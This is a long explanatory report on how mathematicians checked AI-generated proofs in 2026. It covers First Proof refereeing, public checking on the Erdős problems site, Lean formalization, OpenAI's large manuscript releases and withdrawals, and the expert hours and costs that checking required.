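In June, First Proof's editors settled disagreements between referees. One referee called ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 "essentially flawless", while the other wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The editors chose minor revisions. Such decisions depend on the editors' judgement, but First Proof published their reasoning, so outsiders can examine it.

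The October batch used average scores, which leave less to the editors but can let small differences in marking decide the result. Suppose the seven experts on February's Problem 8 had used October's scale from −1 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5, and the five who accepted the proof had all given it 1. The two critics could have given it either 0 or −1 for the same mathematical objection. Two scores of 0 would have made the average 5/7, or about 0.71, and the proof would have passed, while two scores of −1 would have made it 3/7, or about 0.43, and the proof would have failed.

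Discussion works best when somebody has missed an error, because once one person points to a faulty step, everyone else can check it. Public discussion helped change OpenAI's mind about Problem 2. Discussion is less useful when people apply different standards, as on February's Problem 8. In June, the referees could consult each other only for clarification. This makes it harder for a confident referee to sway the others, but a referee who has missed an error may never hear about it.

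A journal referee would ask the author to fill in the joining step. Feng and colleagues thought an AI answer could still be autonomous if the system explained a technical point at a reviewer's request, as long as the full transcript was public and the reviewer supplied no mathematical ideas. But they asked Aletheia nothing, because it takes an expert to know which step to ask about. OpenAI did have its model expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented. This can settle an argument about missing details, but the verdict then applies to a proof written with expert guidance.

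Formalization can settle whether each step follows, but it would not have settled the grade of submission 8A, because the formalization would have stopped at the unproved statement. It also cannot show which meaning of "slice filtration" was meant in the question. Sun adds that much advanced mathematics is still hard to formalize because people have to build and maintain the necessary libraries.

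Mathematicians may still want a proof in ordinary language after a formal proof succeeds. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes the Lean proof of that result as reassuring about correctness but perhaps not easy to digest. Its author therefore produced a version in ordinary language, much of it drafted by ChatGPT, and checked it by hand to the standard of a journal submission.

### How often the June referees agreed

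The editors' written summaries of the June reports give a rough measure of how often the referees agreed. For 21 of the 39 answers, the editors clearly state that every referee who made a recommendation chose the same category. The referees chose rejection for 11 of these, minor revisions for six, major revisions for three and "essentially flawless" for one. The editors report that referees differed on two answers, ProofCouncil's to Problems 1 and 8. They are less explicit about the other 16, so the referees could have been unanimous on anywhere from 21 to 37 answers, or 54% to 95%.

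Even the lower figure is much better than chance. The referees made 100 recommendations in all, so 17 answers had two and 22 had three. Suppose they had picked categories at random, in the same proportions as the final verdicts (5, 12, 3 and 19 out of 39). The chance that two referees agreed would be

(5/39)² + (12/39)² + (3/39)² + (19/39)² ≈ 0.35.

The same sum with cubes gives about 0.15 for three referees, so the expected number of unanimous answers would be 17 × 0.35 + 22 × 0.15, or about nine.

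Neither of the two known differences affected whether an answer passed. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 would have passed in either category, and its answer to Problem 8 would have failed in either. The summaries describe no case in which one referee would have passed an answer that another would have failed, though there could be some among the 16 less explicit summaries.

This agreement may make the verdicts look more reliable than they are. The people who contributed the problems suggested the referees, who worked at the same meeting and could talk to one another. Referees with similar training may also trust the same steps. If three referees each had an independent 30% chance of missing an error, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. If the error were hard for everyone in the field to see, all three would miss it more often.

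Two or three reports are also a small sample of expert opinion. Of the seven experts who judged Aletheia B's answer to February's Problem 8, five accepted the proof and two called it incomplete. If three of them were chosen as referees, 10 of the 35 possible panels would accept the proof unanimously, 20 would accept it by two to one, and five, or one in seven, would call it incomplete by a majority. If only two were chosen, 10 of the 21 possible pairs would disagree.

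## Checking in public on the Erdős problems site and elsewhere

Anyone can post a proof on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, and anyone can check it. Nobody appoints referees, whereas First Proof chose two or three for each June answer. One claim may therefore attract several leading specialists while another gets no reply.

### From a comment to a change of status

Bloom launched the site in 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, mainly for his own use. He added a comment section in August 2025, with code written by ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine. Each problem has its own page with a statement, a status, references and remarks. A claimed solution usually goes through these stages, though not always in this order:

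1. Someone posts a proof, or a link to one, as a comment on the problem's page.
2. Other users look for errors and discuss what the problem means.
3. Someone searches the literature for an earlier solution.
4. The author or another user corrects the proof, and often somebody formalizes it in Lean.
5. Bloom changes the problem's status, cites the solution and thanks the people who helped.

Each discussion, for example in Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, ends with a notice that users are responsible for their own comments and that nobody has verified them. A problem's listed status is more reliable, but it is still one person's judgement. Bloom says in the site's FAQ that not all statuses are up to date, and he advises readers to search the literature before spending much time on an "unsolved" problem. He has no say over the cash prizes Erdős offered for some problems, which the Combinatorics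 Foundation pays only after a reputable journal has published the solution.

The site works best when the author can defend the proof. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn posted progress on Problem 1102, which is about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. He had worked it out without AI. Later that day Terence Tao replied that the argument had a flaw. The two exchanged comments in quick succession until van Doorn convinced Tao that the argument was right. At a journal, an editor would have relayed these comments between author and referee.

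Checking an AI proof sometimes starts with the formal statement. Later that month, news spread that the AI system Aristotle had proved Problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) started a Lean forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and within an hour the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems, such as Bloom, first had to confirm the formal statement.

### Problem 728

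Problem 728 is about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The question is how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2! exactly 12 times, so a gap of 2 is possible when n = 10.

Without further conditions the question is trivial. If b = n, the gap equals a and the two products are identical, so the gap can be any size. Erdős must have had a more restricted question in mind, but the site's statement was vague and users were unsure what he had intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* records what happened next:

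| January 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kevin Barreto | Announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had built from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 4–5 | Forum users | Agreed on the intended question and called the proof a partial result |
| 5 | Barreto | Asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that question |
| 6 | Barreto, using Aristotle | Obtained a Lean proof of the full result |
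| 6 | Boris Alexeev | Ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof |
| After the full proof | A user called KoishiChan | Searched for an earlier solution and found none |
| 11 | Carl Pomerance | Replied that his own earlier method should give a similar result |
| By 27 | Nat Sothanaphan | Wrote an explanation in ordinary language with ChatGPT and checked it by hand |

Lean had also accepted the first proof, but the users noticed that the problem was only partly solved. They also had to decide whether the AI systems had worked alone. Some thought the second proof relied on a human's mathematical observation. Barreto said he had provided none, and Tao's support helped to settle the matter. Tao said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. A Lean file contains no evidence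 of whether a human contributed ideas, so outsiders had to rely on Barreto's account of his conversations with the model.

KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that people thought AI had solved, so the failure to find one here is stronger evidence that none had been published. Forum users also wrote to Pomerance, who had studied closely related divisibility questions in a 2015 paper. He replied that he could probably reach a similar result by modifying that paper's argument and adding a lemma, which turned out to be identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote a note that did so. Although nobody had found a published solution, a specialist could solve the problem by adapting his own methods. A journal editor might well have sent Pomerance the paper at the start, but the forum didn't hear from him until a week after the first announcement.

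The discussion also improved the mathematics. The Lean proof shows that the gap can be about any chosen multiple of log n. Tao noticed that the same argument allows gaps that eventually exceed every such multiple. AI systems solved Problems 729 and 401 within days, and users realised that modified versions of the argument for 728 would settle both. Sothanaphan, a software engineer, combined the three results in one theorem. His write-up lists where the Lean file proves each lemma, so readers can look up any step they doubt.

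### Problem 1196

Liam Price, who often works with Barreto, did not understand the mathematics this well when he gave Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro on 13 April 2026. He was 23, had no advanced training and did not know the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper.

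The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers, such as {4, 6, 9}, in which no member divides another. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the sum of 1/(n log n) over all members n can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows.

The proof can be explained with a random chain of numbers. The chain starts at a very large number, and each step divides by a prime or a power of a prime. From 12, it can divide by 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities proportional to log 2, log 3 and log 2, since a power of a prime gets the same weight as the prime itself. These weights add up to log 12, because 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Dividing by 3 has probability log 3/log 12, about 44%, while 2 and 4 each have a probability of about 28%.

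With a suitable starting point, the chain passes through any large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n). Every number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1, which gives the bound. The weights are values of the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in number theory that nobody had applied to this kind of question.

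Price could see only that the answer looked right. He sent it to Barreto, who recognised its importance and alerted experts. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, one of those who examined it, had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis but got stuck on this one. He called the raw output "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao produced a shorter version. On 4 May Tao announced a paper by eight authors, including Price and Barreto, in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. By 1 June the site listed the problem as proved, with the proof verified in Lean.

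This route spared the experts some work. Price often has a fresh chatbot session check an answer before he shows it to anyone, and Barreto knew enough to judge whether this one deserved a specialist's time. They were also lucky that Lichtman had already spent years on questions related to their problem and knew where earlier attempts had failed.

The experts who came to check the proof also debated how it differed from earlier work. Tao thought that earlier researchers had gone wrong by moving the problem into a continuous setting, and newspaper readers would have seen only this explanation. Another user objected that Erdős's original argument and several later ones were not continuous. Tao then explained more precisely that the earlier methods mainly used a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one uses all its prime factors.

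Tao also asked whether the model had just been lucky, since people were running AI systems on Erdős problems thousands of times and reporting mostly the successes. He suggested repeating the attempt without internet access and publishing the results, good or bad. The consultancy Arb Research then sent him ten new runs, in which it had asked the model not to search the internet. Eight produced a claimed proof, and Tao found from a quick reading that almost all the runs used random chains. Each of the eight answers was under 6,000 bytes, or about two pages, so a specialist could read it in one sitting.

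Less prominent contributions got less attention. By 1 June nobody had replied to a user who proposed an extension of the method and asked whether one step was valid. On the page for Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858*, another user applied the new method in a note they described as a messy result of working with several copies of GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Tao's record of AI contributions

Tao maintains a public database of the problems' statuses and formal statements, and he started an accompanying wiki that records what AI tools have contributed. The wiki separates solutions that AI systems generated largely by themselves from those that people and AI reached together. It has other categories for literature searches, formalizations and rewritten proofs. Entries show whether the outcome was a full solution, a partial result or a failure, and whether anyone has found comparable earlier work.

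These categories matter because "AI solved an Erdős problem" can describe very different events. In February 2026, Scientific American reported, citing Tao's page, that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October. The tools helped mostly by finding solutions that people had already published.

Tao warns readers not to treat the list as a measure of AI's mathematical ability. The problems range from extremely hard to easy but neglected, and it is difficult to tell which is which without an expert search of the literature. People also report successes more often than failures. A formal proof may depend on a mistake in the statement, and even a correct solution may teach mathematicians little if it doesn't explain how it relates to other work. The wiki's entries can change when someone finds an older paper, so a count copied from it can soon be wrong.

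Adamczewski and Bloom share some of these doubts. Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for a few, including the unit distance problem, that were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers.

### Transcripts and compulsory Lean proofs

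First Proof also tried public checking in its summer 2026 community experiment, which asked participants for complete transcripts but did not formally verify their answers. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, had said that a main finding of the June test was "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard FAS. Transcripts can show whether a person supplied a key idea, a point that had confused users discussing Problem 728, but somebody still has to check the proof.

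A transcript can also leave out key parts of the model's reasoning. Price shared his conversation about Problem 1196, including ChatGPT's summary of the model's reasoning. Tao found many abandoned approaches in the summary but no mention of the von Mangoldt function, so it gave no clue to how the model had found the central idea. Other users later asked the model to explain its reasoning, and Tao found the answers somewhat helpful but inconclusive. A rule requiring full transcripts can't reveal reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show users.

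The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024, handled open contributions differently. It studied laws that an operation may obey, such as the commutative law x ∘ y = y ∘ x. Volunteers had to decide whether each of 4,694 laws implies each of the others, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. For instance, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). If x ∘ y is the average of x and y, the commutative law holds, but the associative law fails because (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 4 = 2 and 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 4) = 1.

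Every answer needed a proof that Lean accepted, and the volunteers eventually settled every question. Because Lean checked the proofs, the organisers could take contributions from strangers and automated provers without reading each proof line by line. This removed much of the work that had limited earlier open collaborations. According to Quanta Magazine, Tao expected that moderating and checking contributions might be the biggest challenge in the Polymath Project, where anybody could contribute ideas to a research problem online.

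The method suited these questions unusually well because they all had the same simple form. Once the organisers had translated the laws correctly, they could reuse the translations millions of times. But each Erdős problem needs its own translation, and some require long chains of definitions.

Newer projects are trying compulsory Lean proofs on a wider range of problems. In November 2026, Left to Solve offered 57,410 open problems to anyone with an AI agent and used a proof checker to decide which answers counted. Only 1,939 of them, about 3%, already had a statement in Lean. The site also keeps a "graveyard" of failed attempts and the reasons they failed, which few forums do. Conjectures.io, whose catalogue is *Open problems* (2026), gives contributors the exact Lean statement to prove and offers $6,720 for many of the Erdős problems on its list. By contrast, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*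 collects AI attempts in ordinary language. It labels attempts that nobody has examined "unreviewed", and uses "solved" to mean only that a model has produced a claimed solution.

### More claims than readers

Open checking depends on qualified people choosing to read a proof. Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most of the new AI results on his site came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. Many people who post proofs cannot check them, and some of the longer papers go unread. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Tao has warned of a "proof overload", with results arriving faster than people can review them. In Buzzard's forum thread, Emily Riehl suggested that as mathematical writing becomes easier to produce, authors should take on more of the work, for example by formalizing their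 most delicate arguments.

Some of the best readers have also left. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point now that AI can. Tao has stepped away from the site's community to get his own work done, so the wiki he started now depends more on other people. Willison quotes him as worrying in September that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This would hurt a public forum more than a journal, since people post unfinished work on a forum.

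*Erdős problems in the AI era*, a site that tracks changes to the database, reported that 576 problems were listed as resolved and 645 as unresolved by 17 October 2026. Maintainers had marked 177 existing problems as resolved since September 2025. In the 20 months before that, Bloom's site had moved 111 from open to solved. The maintainers also reversed six decisions, all in October and December 2025. That rate is low, but it excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, and some reversals may have been unrelated to faulty proofs.

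Lean proofs existed for 313 of the 576 resolved problems, or 54%. For the other 263, readers have to rely on human checks of the argument, done either for a journal or less formally.

The database recorded only one change to "resolved" between 9 September and 17 October. People may have been solving fewer problems, or volunteers may have been slower to update the records; the figures don't show which. But by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems that Bloom had selected in August as especially interesting and difficult had solutions, according to the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark page of Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems on these problems. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, which exceeds the total number of resolved problems in the Erdős database.

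## How proofs released by AI companies were checked

A proof on Bloom's site has to wait for a volunteer to read it, but a company can have experts or software check a proof before publishing it. OpenAI arranged very different amounts of checking before three releases in 2026.

| | Unit distance problem (May) | Ten results (August) | 722 manuscripts (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers received | The model's proof and a companion paper by nine mathematicians | A paper, an account of the model's reasoning and Lean proofs | Manuscripts on 372 problems, with Lean proofs for some and ten summaries of the model's reasoning |
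| Who or what had checked the argument | The nine mathematicians, who also simplified it | Lean | Lean, for about 42% of the main results |
| What a sceptical reader still had to check | The shorter proof in the companion paper | Whether each formal statement matches the original problem | The same for the formalized results, and the whole argument for the rest |

### The unit distance disproof

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid of 10,000 points with neighbours 1 apart has 19,800 such pairs, about two for every point. Reducing the spacing to 1/5 raises the number to 56,248, more than five for every point. Points five steps apart along a row or column are then at distance 1, and so are points separated by three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5².

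Larger and finer grids raise this ratio without limit, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, for any positive number ε, every large enough set of n points should have fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. OpenAI's model disproved this. A computer can count the pairs in any one set, but the conjecture allows exceptions among small sets, so no single set can refute it. Checking the disproof therefore required somebody to check a general argument about arbitrarily large sets.

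The nine mathematicians checked that argument and wrote a simpler, shorter version. This is better evidence than a report signed by all nine, because it is hard to simplify a proof without understanding what each step is for. Anyone who distrusts the model's text can read the shorter proof instead, and a reader who gets stuck can write to one of the mathematicians.

### Lean proofs for the August results

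In August, OpenAI relied mainly on Lean to check its proofs. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, the company said the model produced the mathematical arguments and people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs.

A Lean file can look finished without proving its theorem. Lean accepts the false theorem `theorem bad : 2 = 3 := by sorry` with only a warning, because `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. An author can also declare a false statement as an axiom and then cite that axiom as the proof. The command `native_decide` is a less obvious risk, because it makes Lean run a compiled program and accept the answer, so a fault in the compiler could let a false result through.

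In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the Italian technology firm noze looked for all three and found none in the ten main files. The accompanying metadata listed only Lean's three standard axioms. The word `sorry` did appear in the repository's files for Comparator, the program that compares a submitted theorem with a trusted copy. Those files leave the proof blank on purpose, but someone searching the whole repository for `sorry` could have mistaken them for unfinished work.

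Anyone can repeat these checks without knowing the mathematics, but a person still has to compare the formal statements with the original problems, as noze notes. Lean also could not detect the missing citation that Stephen Miller complained about.

### What the October release contained

On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Steve Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

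If 42% of the main results had complete Lean proofs, readers had only the written argument for more than 200 problems. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* gives a lower figure, about a third. The column appeared a month after the release, and OpenAI had promised to add formalizations as it obtained them, so the share should have risen by then. The two figures probably measure different things.

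The company warned in its introduction to the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," a line the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Fortnow's guide groups 188 of the papers, mostly in computer science and combinatorics, into 103 families and puts a badge on each family that has a Lean proof. A family may contain several papers, so a badge does not guarantee that Lean has checked all of them.

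Some of the written arguments were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Lee also asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release and got the reply that at least one of the high-profile results was a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence of an error, because the model might have given the same reply to any very surprising claim. The colleague's complaint matters more, because an unformalized proof that an expert can't follow remains unchecked, even if it is correct.

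### The sign error

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. One of the three was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, predicts that such classes come from shapes defined by polynomial equations.

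A much simpler example shows how a wrong sign can bring down a whole argument. By a standard theorem, a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 must equal zero somewhere in between. Suppose an author wants to apply this to

f(x) = 5x² − 5x + 1

and writes f(0) = −1 by mistake. Since f(1) = 1, the theorem seems to apply. In fact f(0) = 1, so both values are positive, the theorem's condition fails, and the author has proved nothing.

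The conclusion here is still true. Since f(½) = −¼, the author can use ½ instead of 0 and apply the theorem properly. But the same slip with 5x² − 4x + 1, which is never zero, would lead to a false conclusion. An invalid argument therefore leaves the result undecided until someone repairs the argument or refutes the claim.

Suppose a second paper starts from the point where f is zero and builds a geometric shape from it, and a third paper does something similar. If nobody has proved that the point exists, neither paper has established anything about its shape, even if every later step is correct. A referee who read only the second or third paper would then find no error in it.

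OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts in the first days, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some revisions corrected the statement of a result or clarified its assumptions and dependencies rather than repairing a proof, and one replaced an outdated citation. Each withdrawn paper came with an explanation of the flaw. A spokesperson said that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot fix.

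By 10 October the company had changed or withdrawn 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total. Four days was not enough time for experts to read hundreds of technical papers, some of them very long, so this percentage should not be treated as an error rate.

### When one manuscript depends on another

The three withdrawals came from one mistake, and other parts of the release are linked in similar ways. One of the most important results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists, but the same question for rational numbers, or fractions, remained open. The two questions differ because an equation such as 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

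The obvious approach was to reduce the question about whole numbers to the one about fractions. This requires a polynomial equation, with one special unknown t and some extra unknowns, that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is a whole number. Nobody has found such an equation. If we had one, we could attach a copy of it to each unknown in another equation, and the combined system would have a solution in fractions exactly when that other equation had one in whole numbers. A procedure for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. OpenAI's 62-page proof does not need such an equation, as Leech and colleagues explain.

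The proof relies instead on two other new results from the same release. One is about elliptic curves, and the other, "Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2", is about a link between two parts of number theory. Nobody had confirmed either result by 10 October, when Leech and colleagues wrote.

A referee who checks all 62 pages and finds no mistake can therefore conclude only that the theorem holds if the other two results do. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 0.95³, or about 86%. The real chances are unknown, and errors in the papers are probably not independent, since the same model wrote all three and may have made the same kind of mistake more than once.

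The referee also has to check that the papers are consistent with each other. The version of the elliptic curve paper that Leech and colleagues link to is dated 7 October, a day after the release. If a revision adds a condition to a theorem, the referee has to recheck every paper that uses the theorem, even those whose text hasn't changed. This is rarely a concern with textbook theorems.

A journal that rejects papers relying on unaccepted results could not accept the paper on Hilbert's problem until the other two had been accepted. It makes sense for experts to start with the papers that many others depend on, because an error there would affect the most results.

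A Lean proof helps with this problem only if it also proves the borrowed results. If an author instead lists those results as assumptions, Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from them, which is also what the referee found.

### Outside checks in the autumn of 2026

The easiest October result to trust was also one of the longest, a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial ones have real part exactly ½. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing part of the region where zeros might lie.

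According to Leech and colleagues, the formal version of the theorem is nine lines long. It uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the definition is unlikely to be misleading. Somebody outside OpenAI had also repeated the Lean check. A reader could therefore be confident of the theorem after reading nine lines instead of 199 pages, but would not learn why it is true. At least four other manuscripts in the release cite this one, so its Lean proof gives readers more reason to trust them too.

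Other mathematicians checked results by finding their own proofs. One result on Fortnow's list is a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have since proved this result again.

The same thing happened within days to a result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI released on 26 October. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that any method's running time must grow exponentially with n, as 2ⁿ and 1.1ⁿ do. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

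Running the method on a computer would show only how long it took on particular puzzles, not how the time grows as the puzzles get larger, so it could not have settled the matter. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof. Researchers then posted simpler proofs, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic posted a refutation based on an algorithm that one of its own models had found on 16 October. If the simpler proofs borrow OpenAI's main idea, they are not fully independent evidence. But a short proof is much easier to check, and its author must have understood the argument well enough to shorten it.

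Formalization also became much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that in early September a large group of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. By 9 November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. In early November Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof took up tens of thousands of pages. Axiom said the work uncovered 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

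Experts examined these projects and were satisfied with them, but they had been much less happy with a May paper from Meta that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks and turned out to be full of errors. If the later projects are typical, Lean proofs for the October manuscripts that lacked them may not take years. Referees can also rely on a formal version of a standard result instead of trusting a long chain of older papers. Axiom's 96 errors were all in published papers, which makes them a useful comparison for OpenAI's corrections.

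In November, Levent Alpöge proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis says that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½, so the proof also confirms the October manuscript's conclusion that none has real part above 7/8. It does not confirm the manuscript's argument or its results on Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), called the result amazing. He found the announcement unconventional and read it as a tribute to Claude and a record of how a person and a machine had worked together. He looked forward to learning more about the proof as mathematicians "collectively come to understand it".

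Calegari was unhappy that Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, used his blog to announce another proof, by Alessandro Masullo. Calegari did not object to Masullo posting a proof, but thought that Vakil's post implicitly endorsed it and encouraged the press to describe a battle between humans and machines. An outsider could easily take an announcement from the society's president to mean that someone had already checked the proof.

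### Complaints about mass release and the case for it

The October release angered many mathematicians. The next day, a group of professional mathematicians whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association said that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It called publishing more than 700 documents at once a show of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, 金融界 reports. Terence Tao shared the statement.

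Others objected to the use of a model that outsiders could not examine. OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study. The company calls the group independent, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that OpenAI had recently helped assemble it. The group had gathered the views of hundreds of researchers and published recommendations a week before the release. OpenAI said it drew on the recommendations when deciding how to publish, but it did not follow the request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.

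Readers can check a finished proof without access to the model that wrote it, but access would help with unclear passages. After the first First Proof batch, for example, OpenAI had its model expand steps that experts found too brief. Outsiders could not ask the model that wrote the October manuscripts to explain vague sentences, and only ten of the 372 results came with even a summary of the model's reasoning.

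More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal had already signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to TechSpot, the letter warned that companies racing to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematical research. A perfect set of Lean proofs would not answer this objection, because the signatories care about whether people understand the results. Calegari similarly tells students that mathematics is not a race to prove something first by pressing a button.

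OpenAI argued that the release would make further progress possible, and that it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for science. It said it was working towards releasing the model, and promised to fund workshops and conferences where people could study major AI results. It also promised to improve the citations and writing in future releases.

Another good argument for releasing the proofs, which OpenAI did not make in its announcement, is that if the company had kept them to itself, other mathematicians might have spent years on problems its model had already solved, and nobody outside could have looked for errors. Ana Maria Constantin reports in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

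OpenAI could have published in stages, starting with the formalized results, as it had in August, and listing the other problems with a note that proofs would follow. That would have warned people working on those problems without giving referees hundreds of unchecked manuscripts at once. However, experts would have had to wait to read some correct proofs, and rivals might have rushed to publish first. As formalization gets faster, the wait gets shorter and the case for publishing unchecked proofs weakens.

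## How much expert work checking takes

Mathematicians seldom record how many hours they spend checking an AI proof, so this time is harder to find than the cost of producing the proof, which companies set by charging for the text their models process and generate. First Proof's June 2026 batch allows a rough estimate of both.

### Hours and dollars in June

The 30 June referees had 39 answers to grade, and each answer needed two or three reports. They recorded 100 recommendations, or about 3.3 per referee.

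At a two-day meeting, 30 people working eight hours a day have only 480 hours in total, which is just under five hours per recommendation and about 12 hours per answer. The total does not include the time spent by the editors or by the experts who had checked the contributors' own proofs.

Scientific American contrasts the two days with the half a year or more that a typical proof spends in review. Most of that half year must be waiting, since a journal referee typically reads for eight to ten hours. The June referees had an advantage over journal referees because each graded up to four answers to a single problem and had to learn the background only once. Someone checking a single AI proof has to do all that preparation for one text.

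Lauren Williams, one of the organisers of First Proof, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Mathematicians usually do such work for free, but First Proof gave each referee some research funding. Gilbert recalls the problem contributors debating whether they should be paid too, since their problems are so valuable to AI companies.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered all ten problems in about six hours for $117. Its answers needed 20 to 30 expert reports at 4.8 hours each, or 96 to 144 hours of work. Experts would have had to work for about a dollar an hour for the checking to cost as little as the answers. The two costs are much closer for an expensive harness. The UCLA harness cost $4,799, which would pay for the same amount of checking at $33 to $50 an hour.

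The table combines the June costs from Abouzaid and colleagues with the October figures from First Proof. The last column shows each system's total cost divided by its number of passing answers.

| System | Cost of the run | Answers that passed | Cost per passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (June) | $117 | 5 | $23 |
| ProofCouncil (June, without Problem 6) | $3,186 | 6 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness (June) | $4,799 | 5 | $960 |
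| Princeton Momus (June, estimated from list prices) | $1,014 | 1 | $1,014 |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | $36 | 7 | $5 |
| ProofCouncil (October) | $1,888 | 9 | $210 |
| Humanize (October) | About $2,000 | 0 | None passed |

The cost of OpenAI's entry fell 69% between June and October, but the referees' work did not shrink. Jiang and colleagues note that the five October systems submitted 45 answers, each again assigned to two or three referees. That makes 90 to 135 reports, or 3 to 4.5 for each of the 30 referees, who again met for two days. Humanize's ten wrong answers took up more than a fifth of this work. Siege left five problems blank, which the negative marks encouraged, and this saved the referees 10 to 15 reports.

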